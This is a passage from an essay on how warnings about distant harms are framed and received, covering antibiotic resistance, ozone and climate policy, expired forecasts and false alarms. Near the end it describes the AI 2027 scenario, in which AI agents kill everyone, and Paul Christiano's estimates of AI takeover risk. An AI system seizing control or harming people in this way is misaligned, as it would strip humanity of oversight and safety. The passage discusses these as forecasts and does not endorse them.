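Metcalfe, Aldalooj and colleagues (2021), in *Framing superbugs*, tested Wellcome's recommendations by randomly assigning 1,934 people to read one of five texts about resistance. Four combined the recommended kinds of language in different ways, and the fifth came from United Nations material. People who read the recommended language were more likely to donate money or sign a petition. This is better evidence than the survey because the researchers recorded actions, and a petition is at least a step toward policy. But besides timing, the recommendations include simpler wording, a threat to modern medicine and a clear call to action, and we can't tell which of them helped.

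Wellcome's warning against apocalyptic messages is less well supported. Sirota and Juanchich showed 378 people in Britain, most of them young, one of two short films. *Catch*, which the World Health Organization released for a 2017 awareness campaign, is about a father and daughter who live sealed off from each other in a world without working antibiotics. The other film was science fiction on an unrelated subject. Participants then imagined having an ear infection that a doctor said was probably viral, so antibiotics would not help. Those who had seen *Catch* were less inclined to expect or request antibiotics.

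But *Catch* also made participants slightly less willing to take the full course of antibiotics for an imagined bacterial kidney infection that did need them. Since both films were set in the future, the experiment can't show whether a present-day story would have done better. It does show that a future catastrophe can change what people intend to do, at least when they watch a 16-minute film about one family rather than glance at a headline.

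Some ways of describing a harm as present can also reduce support for acting on it. The experiments in *Should we stop referring to the pandemic of antimicrobial resistance as silent?* compared calling resistance an ongoing "pandemic" with calling it an ongoing "silent pandemic". Unusually for this literature, the outcomes included support for government spending and for strict policies on antimicrobial use. Adding "silent" had no clear effect in two experiments. In the third, where participants also learned what "silent" was supposed to mean, it lowered both perceived threat (d = 0.27) and willingness to support or take action (d = 0.35). Campaigners presumably use the word to say that a serious harm is going unnoticed, but readers may conclude that a harm nobody notices can't be very serious, which is a problem for anyone warning about gradual damage.

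### What governments promised

Antimicrobial resistance reached the political agenda even though the forecast was for 2050. The United Nations General Assembly held a high-level meeting on it in September 2016, four months after O'Neill's final report, and the G7 and G20 took it up in the same period. But the UN meeting's declaration contained no numerical target for reducing deaths, and by 2019 Wellcome was complaining that leaders' interest had not led to enough concrete action.

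Governments met again at the United Nations in September 2024 and this time set a target. They agreed to reduce the 4.95 million annual deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 percent, or about 495,000 a year, by 2030. They also set a goal of $100 million to help countries pay for national plans. O'Neill had estimated that a global response would cost up to $40 billion over ten years, which is 400 times that amount.

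The present-day death count may well have contributed to the firmer promise in 2024, though perhaps not by causing alarm. Governments needed a count before they could promise to cut deaths by a tenth. But eight years of lobbying and a pandemic also separated the two meetings, so we can't tell whether governments would have made a similar promise with only the old forecast.

The declaration's promises were vaguer where the costs were more obvious. An early draft would have committed governments to cutting antimicrobial use in farming by 30 percent, but the final text commits them only to reducing it "meaningfully". Public opinion may have been part of the difficulty in some places. Before the meeting, the Trinity Challenge, a charity that funds work on health threats, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 2,419 people in six middle-income countries about 45 policies that the declaration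 might include. After participants learned about and discussed the issue, support rose for 43 of the 45. Support for clean water, sanitation and vaccination averaged 96 percent. Participants in Brazil and Colombia were less supportive of keeping medically important antibiotics out of food production than those in Africa and Asia, possibly because farming matters so much to both economies.

This polling covered actual policies, unlike most of the health experiments. The increase followed both information and discussion, and the published summary doesn't separate their effects or mention any change in how organizers described the timing of the harm.

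Funding has been harder to secure than agreement. In 2025 the British government said it would stop funding the Fleming Fund, a £265 million program that helped poorer countries track resistant infections. It did so even though its own review had made the issue famous and the present-day death toll was by then well known. That year the Trinity Challenge awarded £1 million to two teams working on access to antibiotics.

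### What carries over to other risks

Drawing on the history of smoking, campaigners on other issues can ask whether the harm falls on people who didn't choose it. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot is in roughly the smoker's position, and people will say it was their own decision. A graduate who can't find a first job because firms have bought AI systems instead is closer to the waiter who breathes customers' smoke. In a global catastrophe caused by AI, nearly all the victims would be bystanders, including people who had never used it. Campaigners can make this point as easily about a harm in 2035 as about one today.

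Other advantages of the smoke-free campaigns are harder to reproduce. A waiter could see who was smoking, and the smoker could fix the problem by smoking somewhere else. Drug resistance comes from patients, doctors and farmers in every country, and a family that loses someone to a resistant infection can almost never trace it to a particular prescription. Rejected job applicants have the same trouble tracing their rejection to AI. A smoking ban also clears the air on the day it begins, so voters can notice the benefit before the next election. When a policy on resistance succeeds, infections keep responding to treatment, which people already expect, and voters tend not to reward that kind of prevention.

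The 2024 declaration could set a target of 10 percent fewer deaths than in 2019 because there were deaths to count. There is no such count for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to set targets for something it can count, such as the number of AI systems that outside experts have tested before release. It would then have to persuade people that this number is related to the danger.

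## Ozone and climate: two policy histories

In September 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They feared that CFCs would cause more skin cancer by thinning the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs had harmed anyone. Nine months later, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had already begun. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which would have obliged it to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

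These outcomes are the opposite of what one would expect if present harms prompted more action than future ones. The usual reply is that the ozone harm had become visible by 1987. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* tells the popular version, in which world leaders "sprang into action" after scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but the dates only partly fit that story.

| Date | What happened | What scientists had observed |
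|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | No loss; the harm was a prediction |
| 1974 to 1977 | Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half | No loss |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols | No loss |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which contains no controls | No published finding of a hole |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | A large seasonal loss in one region, cause unproven |
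| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC use | The same regional loss, cause still unproven |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports on the cause | Losses over the northern hemisphere too, with CFCs responsible |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 | Widespread loss with a known cause |

Even the last rows describe a loss of ozone, and most of the expected cancers were still decades away.

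### Spray cans and a distant forecast

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who later led an expedition to investigate the ozone hole, says in *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023) that the forecast at the time was a loss of a few percent of ozone in 100 years. She compares this with the way people used to talk about climate change, and says the forecast was still enough to turn consumers away from spray cans.

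Discounting gives little reason to expect consumers to give up aerosol sprays to prevent a distant harm. A loss of 100 a century from now is valued at about 5 today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and at about 4 on the hyperbolic curve with k = 0.25. But switching to a roll-on deodorant cost consumers very little, so even a heavily discounted future benefit could exceed the cost.

Lawmakers also acted on the prediction. In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. The agency banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols the next year, and American production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

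This is good evidence that a forecast can lead to a rule, but it is less clear what forecast the public had heard. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) includes in its timeline a February 1975 episode of the sitcom *All in the Family* about CFCs destroying the ozone layer and killing everybody. Viewers who gave up hairspray after that were probably not thinking of the few percent forecast for 2074. Makers of CFC-free sprays also began campaigning against CFCs in August 1975, and deodorant companies pointed out that a roll-on lasted longer.

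Most Europeans were much less interested, although their governments had access to the same science. Those governments mostly settled for voluntary codes, and Britain, which exported CFCs, listened closely to its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. A distant forecast was followed by a ban in one place and very little action in another, so the forecast alone can't explain the ban.

The consumer response also had limits. Andersen and colleagues report that total emissions stayed roughly level from 1975 to 1984 as producers found new uses for CFCs, for instance in electronics. Shoppers could stop buying aerosol hairspray, but they could not easily avoid a solvent used to clean circuit boards. By 1982 official enthusiasm had also faded. Members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

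### What the hole changed

Governments had already committed to further talks when the ozone hole became public. At Vienna in March 1985, they authorized the United Nations Environment Programme to reopen negotiations on CFC controls, aiming to finish within two years. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s.

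Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the negotiations to a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). He recalls that most scientists at the time considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease. Benedick concludes that the treaty imposed real costs to guard against "speculative future dangers".

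Benedick had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was drawing lessons for climate change and wanted governments to act before they had proof. But Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, also found the records of the talks consistent with the claim that negotiators had set the hole aside. Doing so was practical, since the talks could have collapsed if negotiators had rested their case on Antarctica and researchers had then found a natural cause. Scientists had proposed a mechanism for the forecast loss but had not yet agreed on one for the observed loss.

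*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) makes the best case for the popular story. It shows that NASA's pictures of the hole reached the negotiators even though the hole was not officially under discussion. Bob Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed the pictures to delegates at the start of the Montreal talks. One delegate compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson later said that the images had particularly affected delegates from the European Community, which had been the main opponent of controls. The public also saw the images, in a documentary about the hole that aired on British television on 3 September 1987, days before the final round of talks.

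Given these recollections, the hole probably helped weaken European resistance. Grevsmühl and Briday call the effect important but unquantifiable, and some of their findings are reasons not to overstate it. Only a few images circulated before the treaty, and the issue received less attention than the Chernobyl disaster. *New Scientist* covered ozone often in those two years but printed no pictures of the hole. The news also did not reduce emissions by itself. They rose quickly from 1985 to 1987, whereas they had stopped growing after the 1974 forecast.

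### Forecast deaths in the White House

The ozone hole is an even weaker explanation for why the United States wanted deep cuts. By February 1987, the State Department and the EPA were pressing for a 95 percent reduction in CFCs over the objections of several other departments. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel became notorious for a leaked plan to have people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

In a May memo, the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). In June, President Reagan overruled the objectors and approved every option that the State Department supported.

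Those estimates of lives saved were all forecasts, and the EPA projected cancer deaths through 2165. The relatively low discount rate that officials used therefore mattered, as Sunstein notes.

The memo probably did more to protect the American position than to create it, since the State Department and the EPA had already been arguing for larger cuts for months. Reagan was also under pressure from the Senate, which had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action, and from his Secretary of State, George Shultz, who lobbied for the treaty. The National Security Archive calls what happened in the days before the decision something of a mystery.

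### From half to nothing

The evidence that observed harm influenced ozone policy is strongest for the period after the 1987 treaty. In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had declined between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs were also to blame for the Antarctic hole. Two years later, governments replaced the treaty's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. The chemicals, companies and treaty were the same as in 1987, so comparing these two decisions is a much better way to judge the influence of observed harm than comparing two different problems.

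Even in this case, more had changed than the timing of the harm. The panel's findings implied that the models behind the treaty had underestimated future ozone losses. Governments now knew that merely stabilizing the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would leave the Antarctic loss permanent. Imperial Chemical Industries had also come to expect profits from substitutes, so Britain had less to lose from stronger measures.

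### A pierced shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar puts more weight on what ordinary people could picture. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he argues that most people learn little science, so a scientific problem catches on only if they can understand it through ideas they already have. Ozone loss fit a familiar idea, which Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains with the spaceship in *Star Trek*, whose crew is in trouble once its shields go down. Ungar also argues that ozone loss produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate, concrete risk that bears on everyday life. In his view, climate change had neither advantage and stayed in a "public limbo".

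The ozone loss over Antarctica looked like a hole partly because of how NASA mapped it. The ozone had thinned but not disappeared. NASA's scientists sorted about 140,000 daily measurements into a few bands and gave each band its own color, which made a gradual decline toward the pole look like a gap with an edge. Liu and colleagues' experiments similarly reduced a slow change in temperature to whether a lake froze. If their results apply to the ozone map, it would have alarmed people more than Farman's graph did. Farman recalled that his paper drew its first important public reactions only after the satellite maps appeared.

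Ungar's sense of immediacy seems to concern how close a risk feels rather than when it will occur. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, Solomon said that ozone felt urgent because people connected it with skin cancer and "impacts in our own time". Yet she told Drollette that consumers had first responded to a forecast for the following century. Both statements can be true if people felt close to the illness, however distant the forecast harm, since most people have had a sunburn and many know someone who has had cancer.

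The shield metaphor explains less than it seems to. Europeans in the 1970s could have pictured a shield as easily as Americans, but they mostly didn't act. "Greenhouse" is also an everyday image, though not a frightening one, since people associate greenhouses with growing vegetables. With only two cases to compare, a clever observer can nearly always find a metaphor that seems to explain why one policy succeeded.

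People can also remember an image without understanding the problem it represents. *Regarding the Montreal Protocol communication after the Kigali Amendment* (Conde and Meira-Cartea, 2023) cites research in which most secondary school students in Spain and Italy believed that the ozone hole causes climate change. Someone who believes this may think climate change is already being solved.

### Hansen and the summer of 1988

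On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heat wave, Hansen clearly presented climate change to the Senate energy committee as already happening. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) said the greenhouse effect had been detected "and it is changing our climate now". The world was almost 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average, and he put the probability of that much warming occurring by chance at about 1 percent.

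Hansen's testimony was more cautious than the news coverage. He was 99 percent confident that the warming was real, but claimed only "a high degree of confidence" about its cause. The news report that the Associated Press (2018) republished merged the two claims, saying there was only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. But it also reported his warning that nobody could blame the drought then under way on the greenhouse effect.

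Hansen thought the average person might soon notice the warming. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked among the hottest third between 1950 and 1980. He estimated from his model that the chance of such a summer in Washington had risen from 33 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. If the true figure was 50 percent, a third of Washington's hot summers would not have been hot without the warming, but nobody could tell which ones. Moore and colleagues found that people adjust their idea of normal weather within a few years, which would have made the warming even harder to notice.

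The testimony did affect the early stages of policy uptake. It made headlines around the world, and within weeks members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Craig (2008). George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to rally other countries against global warming.

That interest depended heavily on the weather. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that scientists' claims had attracted little public attention until the drought, and that people became less receptive as their concern about the drought faded. The drought was a focusing event with a weak link to the risk. Warming continued after the rain returned, but the most vivid apparent evidence of it was gone, whereas the ozone hole returned every spring.

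Geographic proximity does not explain ozone's advantage over climate change as a policy issue. The drought was in the American Midwest, while the ozone hole was over Antarctica, where almost no one lives.

In 1992 more than 180 countries, including the United States, signed a framework convention on climate change. It set no binding limits on emissions, mainly because American negotiators resisted them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did set limits, and would have required the United States to cut emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels. Months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate had unanimously opposed any agreement that would harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

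### Costs, substitutes and producers

Sunstein attributes the difference between the two treaties mainly to how much American officials thought each would cost and benefit the United States.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion, with a range from $91 billion to $852 billion |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | Well below the cost, in the most influential analyses |
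| Duties of developing countries | A ten-year delay, then cuts | None |
| US Senate | Approved it unanimously | Unanimously opposed such a treaty in advance |

The EPA's estimates for the Montreal Protocol imply benefits 170 times the cost. By the same estimates, the United States would have gained $1,373 billion, or 65 times its costs, even if it had made the cuts alone. These figures depend on the agency's discount rate and the value it placed on a life, and Sunstein doesn't vouch for them. He argues only that people in power believed something like them. That belief was reasonable, since the treaty would have lost money only if the EPA had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by more than a factor of 170.

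Europe is a useful check on this argument because it changed sides. Its governments resisted controls on CFCs, which its companies exported, and later supported Kyoto, which required less of some of them than it appeared to. Germany's target was to cut emissions by 8 percent from 1990 levels, but they had already fallen by 10 percent by 1997, largely because East German industry had collapsed. Costs predict the positions of both sides on both problems fairly well, whereas it is hard to explain both reversals by saying that Americans respond to forecasts and Europeans to present harms, or vice versa.

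Part of the cost difference comes from who made the pollutants. Solomon told Drollette that perhaps 15 companies in the world produced CFCs, which made up only 2 percent of the business of DuPont, the largest of them. These companies also expected to sell the replacements. A company that owns a mountain full of coal can't expect to profit from solar panels in the same way. At Hansen's hearing, Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, a coal state, was already asking whether technology could reduce the emissions so that his state could keep using its coal.

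Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion. But this supports an explanation based on cost more than it undermines one, because a rule that affects nearly everybody's heating, driving and farming will be expensive and have many opponents.

The availability of substitutes explains less than people often assume, at least about the treaty itself. Replacements for aerosol propellants were available in the 1970s, but those for refrigerants took longer. Grevsmühl and Briday note that industry had made only slight progress on substitutes by the mid-1980s, and that even the largest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months of negotiations. Sunstein describes an earlier shift, in which DuPont supported an international freeze on emissions in 1986. The treaty required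 much more than a freeze, so both accounts may be right.

### What two cases can settle

Governments sometimes act on harm they cannot yet see, as the United States did when it banned aerosols before scientists had observed any loss of ozone. Hansen's testimony gave credible news of a present harm but did not produce a binding law, so such news is not always enough.

But we can't tell from two cases how much the framing mattered. Ozone and climate differed in cost, the number of producers, the availability of substitutes and how easily people could picture the harm. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes even if framing had no effect. The sample is also biased. Writers chose this pair because one treaty famously succeeded and the other disappointed, so historians could learn more from forgotten warnings.

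The frames were mixed. By 1987, people warning about ozone could point to an existing hole, while Hansen illustrated his talk with maps of how hot July might be in 2029. Polls since then have found that most people think climate change is happening now, so a lack of present-tense messages is unlikely to be holding back policy today.

Cost and framing are also hard to separate because a warning can change the cost of a rule. If the 1974 forecast led Americans to give up CFC sprays, it also gave American companies a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to lose from a treaty. The low cost that Sunstein treats as the main cause of American support may therefore have been partly a result of the earlier warning. No similar boycott made fossil fuels cheaper to give up before Kyoto.

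Waiting for visible harm would have been a poor strategy for ozone. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from 0.6 to over 2 parts per billion, before anyone could see an effect, and some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century. The negotiators at Montreal therefore wrote a treaty that governments could tighten, and set up expert panels to review the evidence regularly. This allowed supporters to secure a 50 percent cut based on a forecast and seek the remaining cuts when measurements became available.

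## Warnings with dates, and what happens when the date passes

The 1974 ozone forecast was for a loss of a few percent over a century, so there was no set date on which to check it. Many later warnings have been more specific about timing. In 2018, news outlets warned that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophic climate change, and the AI scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has a year in its title. A date can make a distant harm feel near, but it also lets critics say the warning was wrong once the date passes.

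### By 2030, or in seven years

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue against using climate deadlines. They say one reason deadlines appeal to campaigners is that everyone knows what it is like to run out of time, while few people have a feel for a gigaton of carbon dioxide.

The wording of a date can change how near it feels. Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, told 400 people that the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah either "by 2064" or "in 41 years", which meant the same thing at the time. The wait felt shorter to people who read "41 years", by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.21). A news app then sent 23,035 users a notification about drought displacing 700 million people. When it said "in 7 years", 2.5 percent of recipients clicked, compared with 1.9 percent when it said "by 2030".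 Both versions referred to the same year, so neither should have been harder to believe, unlike the nearer dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI and jobs.

King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes this research as showing increased support for action, which overstates the findings. Clicks measure attention rather than support. In the donation test, 295 people chose whether a charity for Andean bears or one for sea turtles might receive $100. The bear charity won 54 percent of the choices when people read how many years the bears had left, and 41 percent when they read the year of extinction. But every extra choice for the bears was one fewer for the sea turtles, so the test doesn't show that anyone became more generous. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, who measured policy support, found that it did not rise when they made climate impacts seem near.

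### "12 years left"

The 12-year deadline came from an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel concluded that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years after the report. Headline writers used only the lower figure and presented the date when the world might pass 1.5°C as a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Asayama and colleagues expect the impacts to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual, with no abrupt change in 2030.

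Some critics feared that the deadline would make people give up. Patrice Kohl, a communication researcher at the University of Central Florida, tested this with a colleague on more than 1,000 people. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action, another read an article that mentioned a deadline and refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, people who read about the deadline thought climate change was more severe and were more supportive of political action (Wells, 2021, *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action*). They also felt more able to do something about it, so the deadline does not seem to have caused despair.

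The experiment is weaker evidence for deadlines. Because the control group read nothing, some of the gain may come from reading any article about climate change. The article that refuted the deadline also made people feel more able to act. The deadline article clearly raised support for political action and the refutation did not, but this doesn't show that the two groups differ.

Asayama and colleagues raise other objections that Kohl's experiment didn't test. Governments under pressure to meet a deadline may find ways to move it. They could let the temperature pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it down later, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would postpone the deadline without cutting emissions. Politicians could also use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures. And if 2030 comes without a disaster, people may become cynical about climate science. Kohl's participants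 couldn't show that reaction, because the deadline was still years away.

Some climate deadlines have already passed. In a 2017 *Nature* essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate", seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) raised the question of what should happen next. Campaigners who keep asking for the same cuts seem to admit that the deadline was flexible, while those who take it literally have to say that the goal is nearly lost.

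### Forty-eight expired forecasts

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) looked for common features in forecasts of climate catastrophe. They found 79 forecasts made since the first Earth Day in 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. About 43 percent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

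The summary says the apocalypse is always about 20 years away, because forecasts made before 2000 placed it 22 years ahead on average and later ones 21. But many of the warnings had shorter deadlines. Only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired by the end of 2020, within about two decades of being made.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts like this can undermine trust in the underlying science, much of which is solid. For example, a scientist may be right about sea level while a campaigner wrongly predicts flooding, because people can build defenses. When the flood doesn't come, the public may doubt the sea level forecast too.

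This is plausible, but they counted forecasts and did not measure whether anyone's trust fell. The record is also bound to look bad because, as Rode points out, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing. Nobody would be left to record one that came true. This doesn't excuse failed forecasts of disasters that people would survive, such as the "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" that Prince Charles repeatedly warned of. He did say it would happen if nobody acted, and a warning can prevent the harm it describes, as the early ozone warnings may have helped to do. But any failed forecaster can use that defense, so it is convincing only if the forecaster said in advance how much action would be enough.

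Forecasters also have an incentive to sound certain. Rode and Fischbeck found that 81 percent of scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with less than half of other people's, and that forecasts that didn't mention it had a larger presence online. Yet *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* reports that climate scientists who express some uncertainty can gain credibility, within limits. A scientist may therefore have to choose between reaching more people and being more credible.

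### What people do after a false alarm

Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms much more directly for weather warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter.

Studies disagree on whether a county's false alarm rate predicts how people respond to tornado warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done within a month of a warning, and found that the county rate did predict their response. They also cite an analysis of past tornadoes in which a high false alarm rate in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29 to 40 percent. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the county rate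 did not predict whether they protected themselves. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action.

Both teams found that people's impressions of the false alarm rate had little to do with the real one. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false. A failed prediction of the end of the world gets much more publicity, so tornado research may understate how much such a failure damages the forecaster's reputation.

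In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people who received 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations trusted and followed the advice less than people who received 29 in 45. The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decisions.

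A rare warning of a huge disaster is closer to the AI case. In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the Japanese government issued its first advisory that a much larger earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, had become more likely than usual. Official guidelines put the chance of the larger earthquake at about 0.4 percent within a week, and it did not happen that week. Days later, Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed people in the affected region for *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*. About 74 percent wanted the government to issue such advisories again, many of them with a better explanation to the public, and only 5 percent wanted it to stop.

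The quiet week did not turn many people against the warnings, but respondents planned fewer precautions for the next advisory than people surveyed a year earlier, except for checking their emergency supplies. They may have learned that an advisory does not mean a disaster is likely, which would be a sensible correction. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the survey question included the probability of an earthquake, and respondents planned fewer precautions even when that probability was high.

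Many people also took the advisory as a prediction. Ohtani and Hayashi cite a University of Tokyo survey from that week in which about three in four people expected an earthquake of some size, although officials and newspapers had repeatedly put the chance of a huge one at one in several hundred. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as levels of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because compliance falls most when people take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Giving no warning is also risky, as the failure to warn people before the 2019 eruption of Whakaari, in New Zealand, drew lasting criticism.

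### Dated forecasts about AI

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI agents build smarter and smarter successors and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They later moved their forecast for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and their forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", although the revision gave no date for that. Kokotajlo said the authors' timelines already ran past 2027 when they published the scenario.

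AI Futures Project has since moved some dates closer again. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. The error is fairly small for a forecast of this kind, but it is enough for 2027 to end without the events people associate with the title.

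Amodei's unemployment forecast has a wider window, so it can't be definitively proved wrong until May 2030, but he was already changing his message a year after making it.

The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Field (2026) used a phrase that sounds more like a countdown than a probability in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, which refers to "our rapidly collapsing safety timeline".

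Christiano also gave numbers, and they answer different questions:

- He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- Over three years he put it near 50 percent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
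- He saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. This concerns what AI could do, which is different from what it will do.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster over the next three years at 20 percent, and no disaster happens. The forecaster has not made an error, because a 20 percent risk means an 80 percent chance of no disaster. Among 100 such forecasts about unrelated risks, about 80 should pass without a disaster. If all 100 did, the forecasts would have been too high.

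A quiet period is still some evidence against the forecaster. Imagine a listener who is undecided between this forecaster and a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent, and gives each a 50 percent chance of being right. The forecaster expected calm with probability 0.80 and the skeptic with probability 0.99. Afterward, the listener should put the chance that the forecaster is right at

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45

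The table shows how this chance falls for forecasts of different strengths, and what happens if the forecaster repeats the same warning for ten quiet periods in a row.

| Stated risk per period | Chance the forecaster is right, after one quiet period | After ten quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 11% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | Practically 0 |

The story of the boy who cried wolf therefore describes the response to repeated false alarms fairly well, but not the response to a first one. A forecaster who says the disaster will definitely happen, however, loses all credibility after one quiet period.

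The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's figures, assuming his 10 percent and 50 percent rest on the same conditions. The chance of getting through the first year is then 0.9 and the chance of getting through all three is 0.5, so the chance of getting through the last two, given the first, is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. Reaching November 2027 without a takeover would not prove him wrong, because someone who accepts his figures should still put the risk over the next two years at about 44 percent.

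Probabilities can also protect bad forecasters from being proved wrong. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, reproduces an advertisement showing that in 1990 Browning spoke of a 50-50 chance of an earthquake around New Madrid on December 3. By his figure, a quiet day was as likely as an earthquake, but 50 percent was absurdly high for a single day in a region that had last had great earthquakes in 1811 and 1812.

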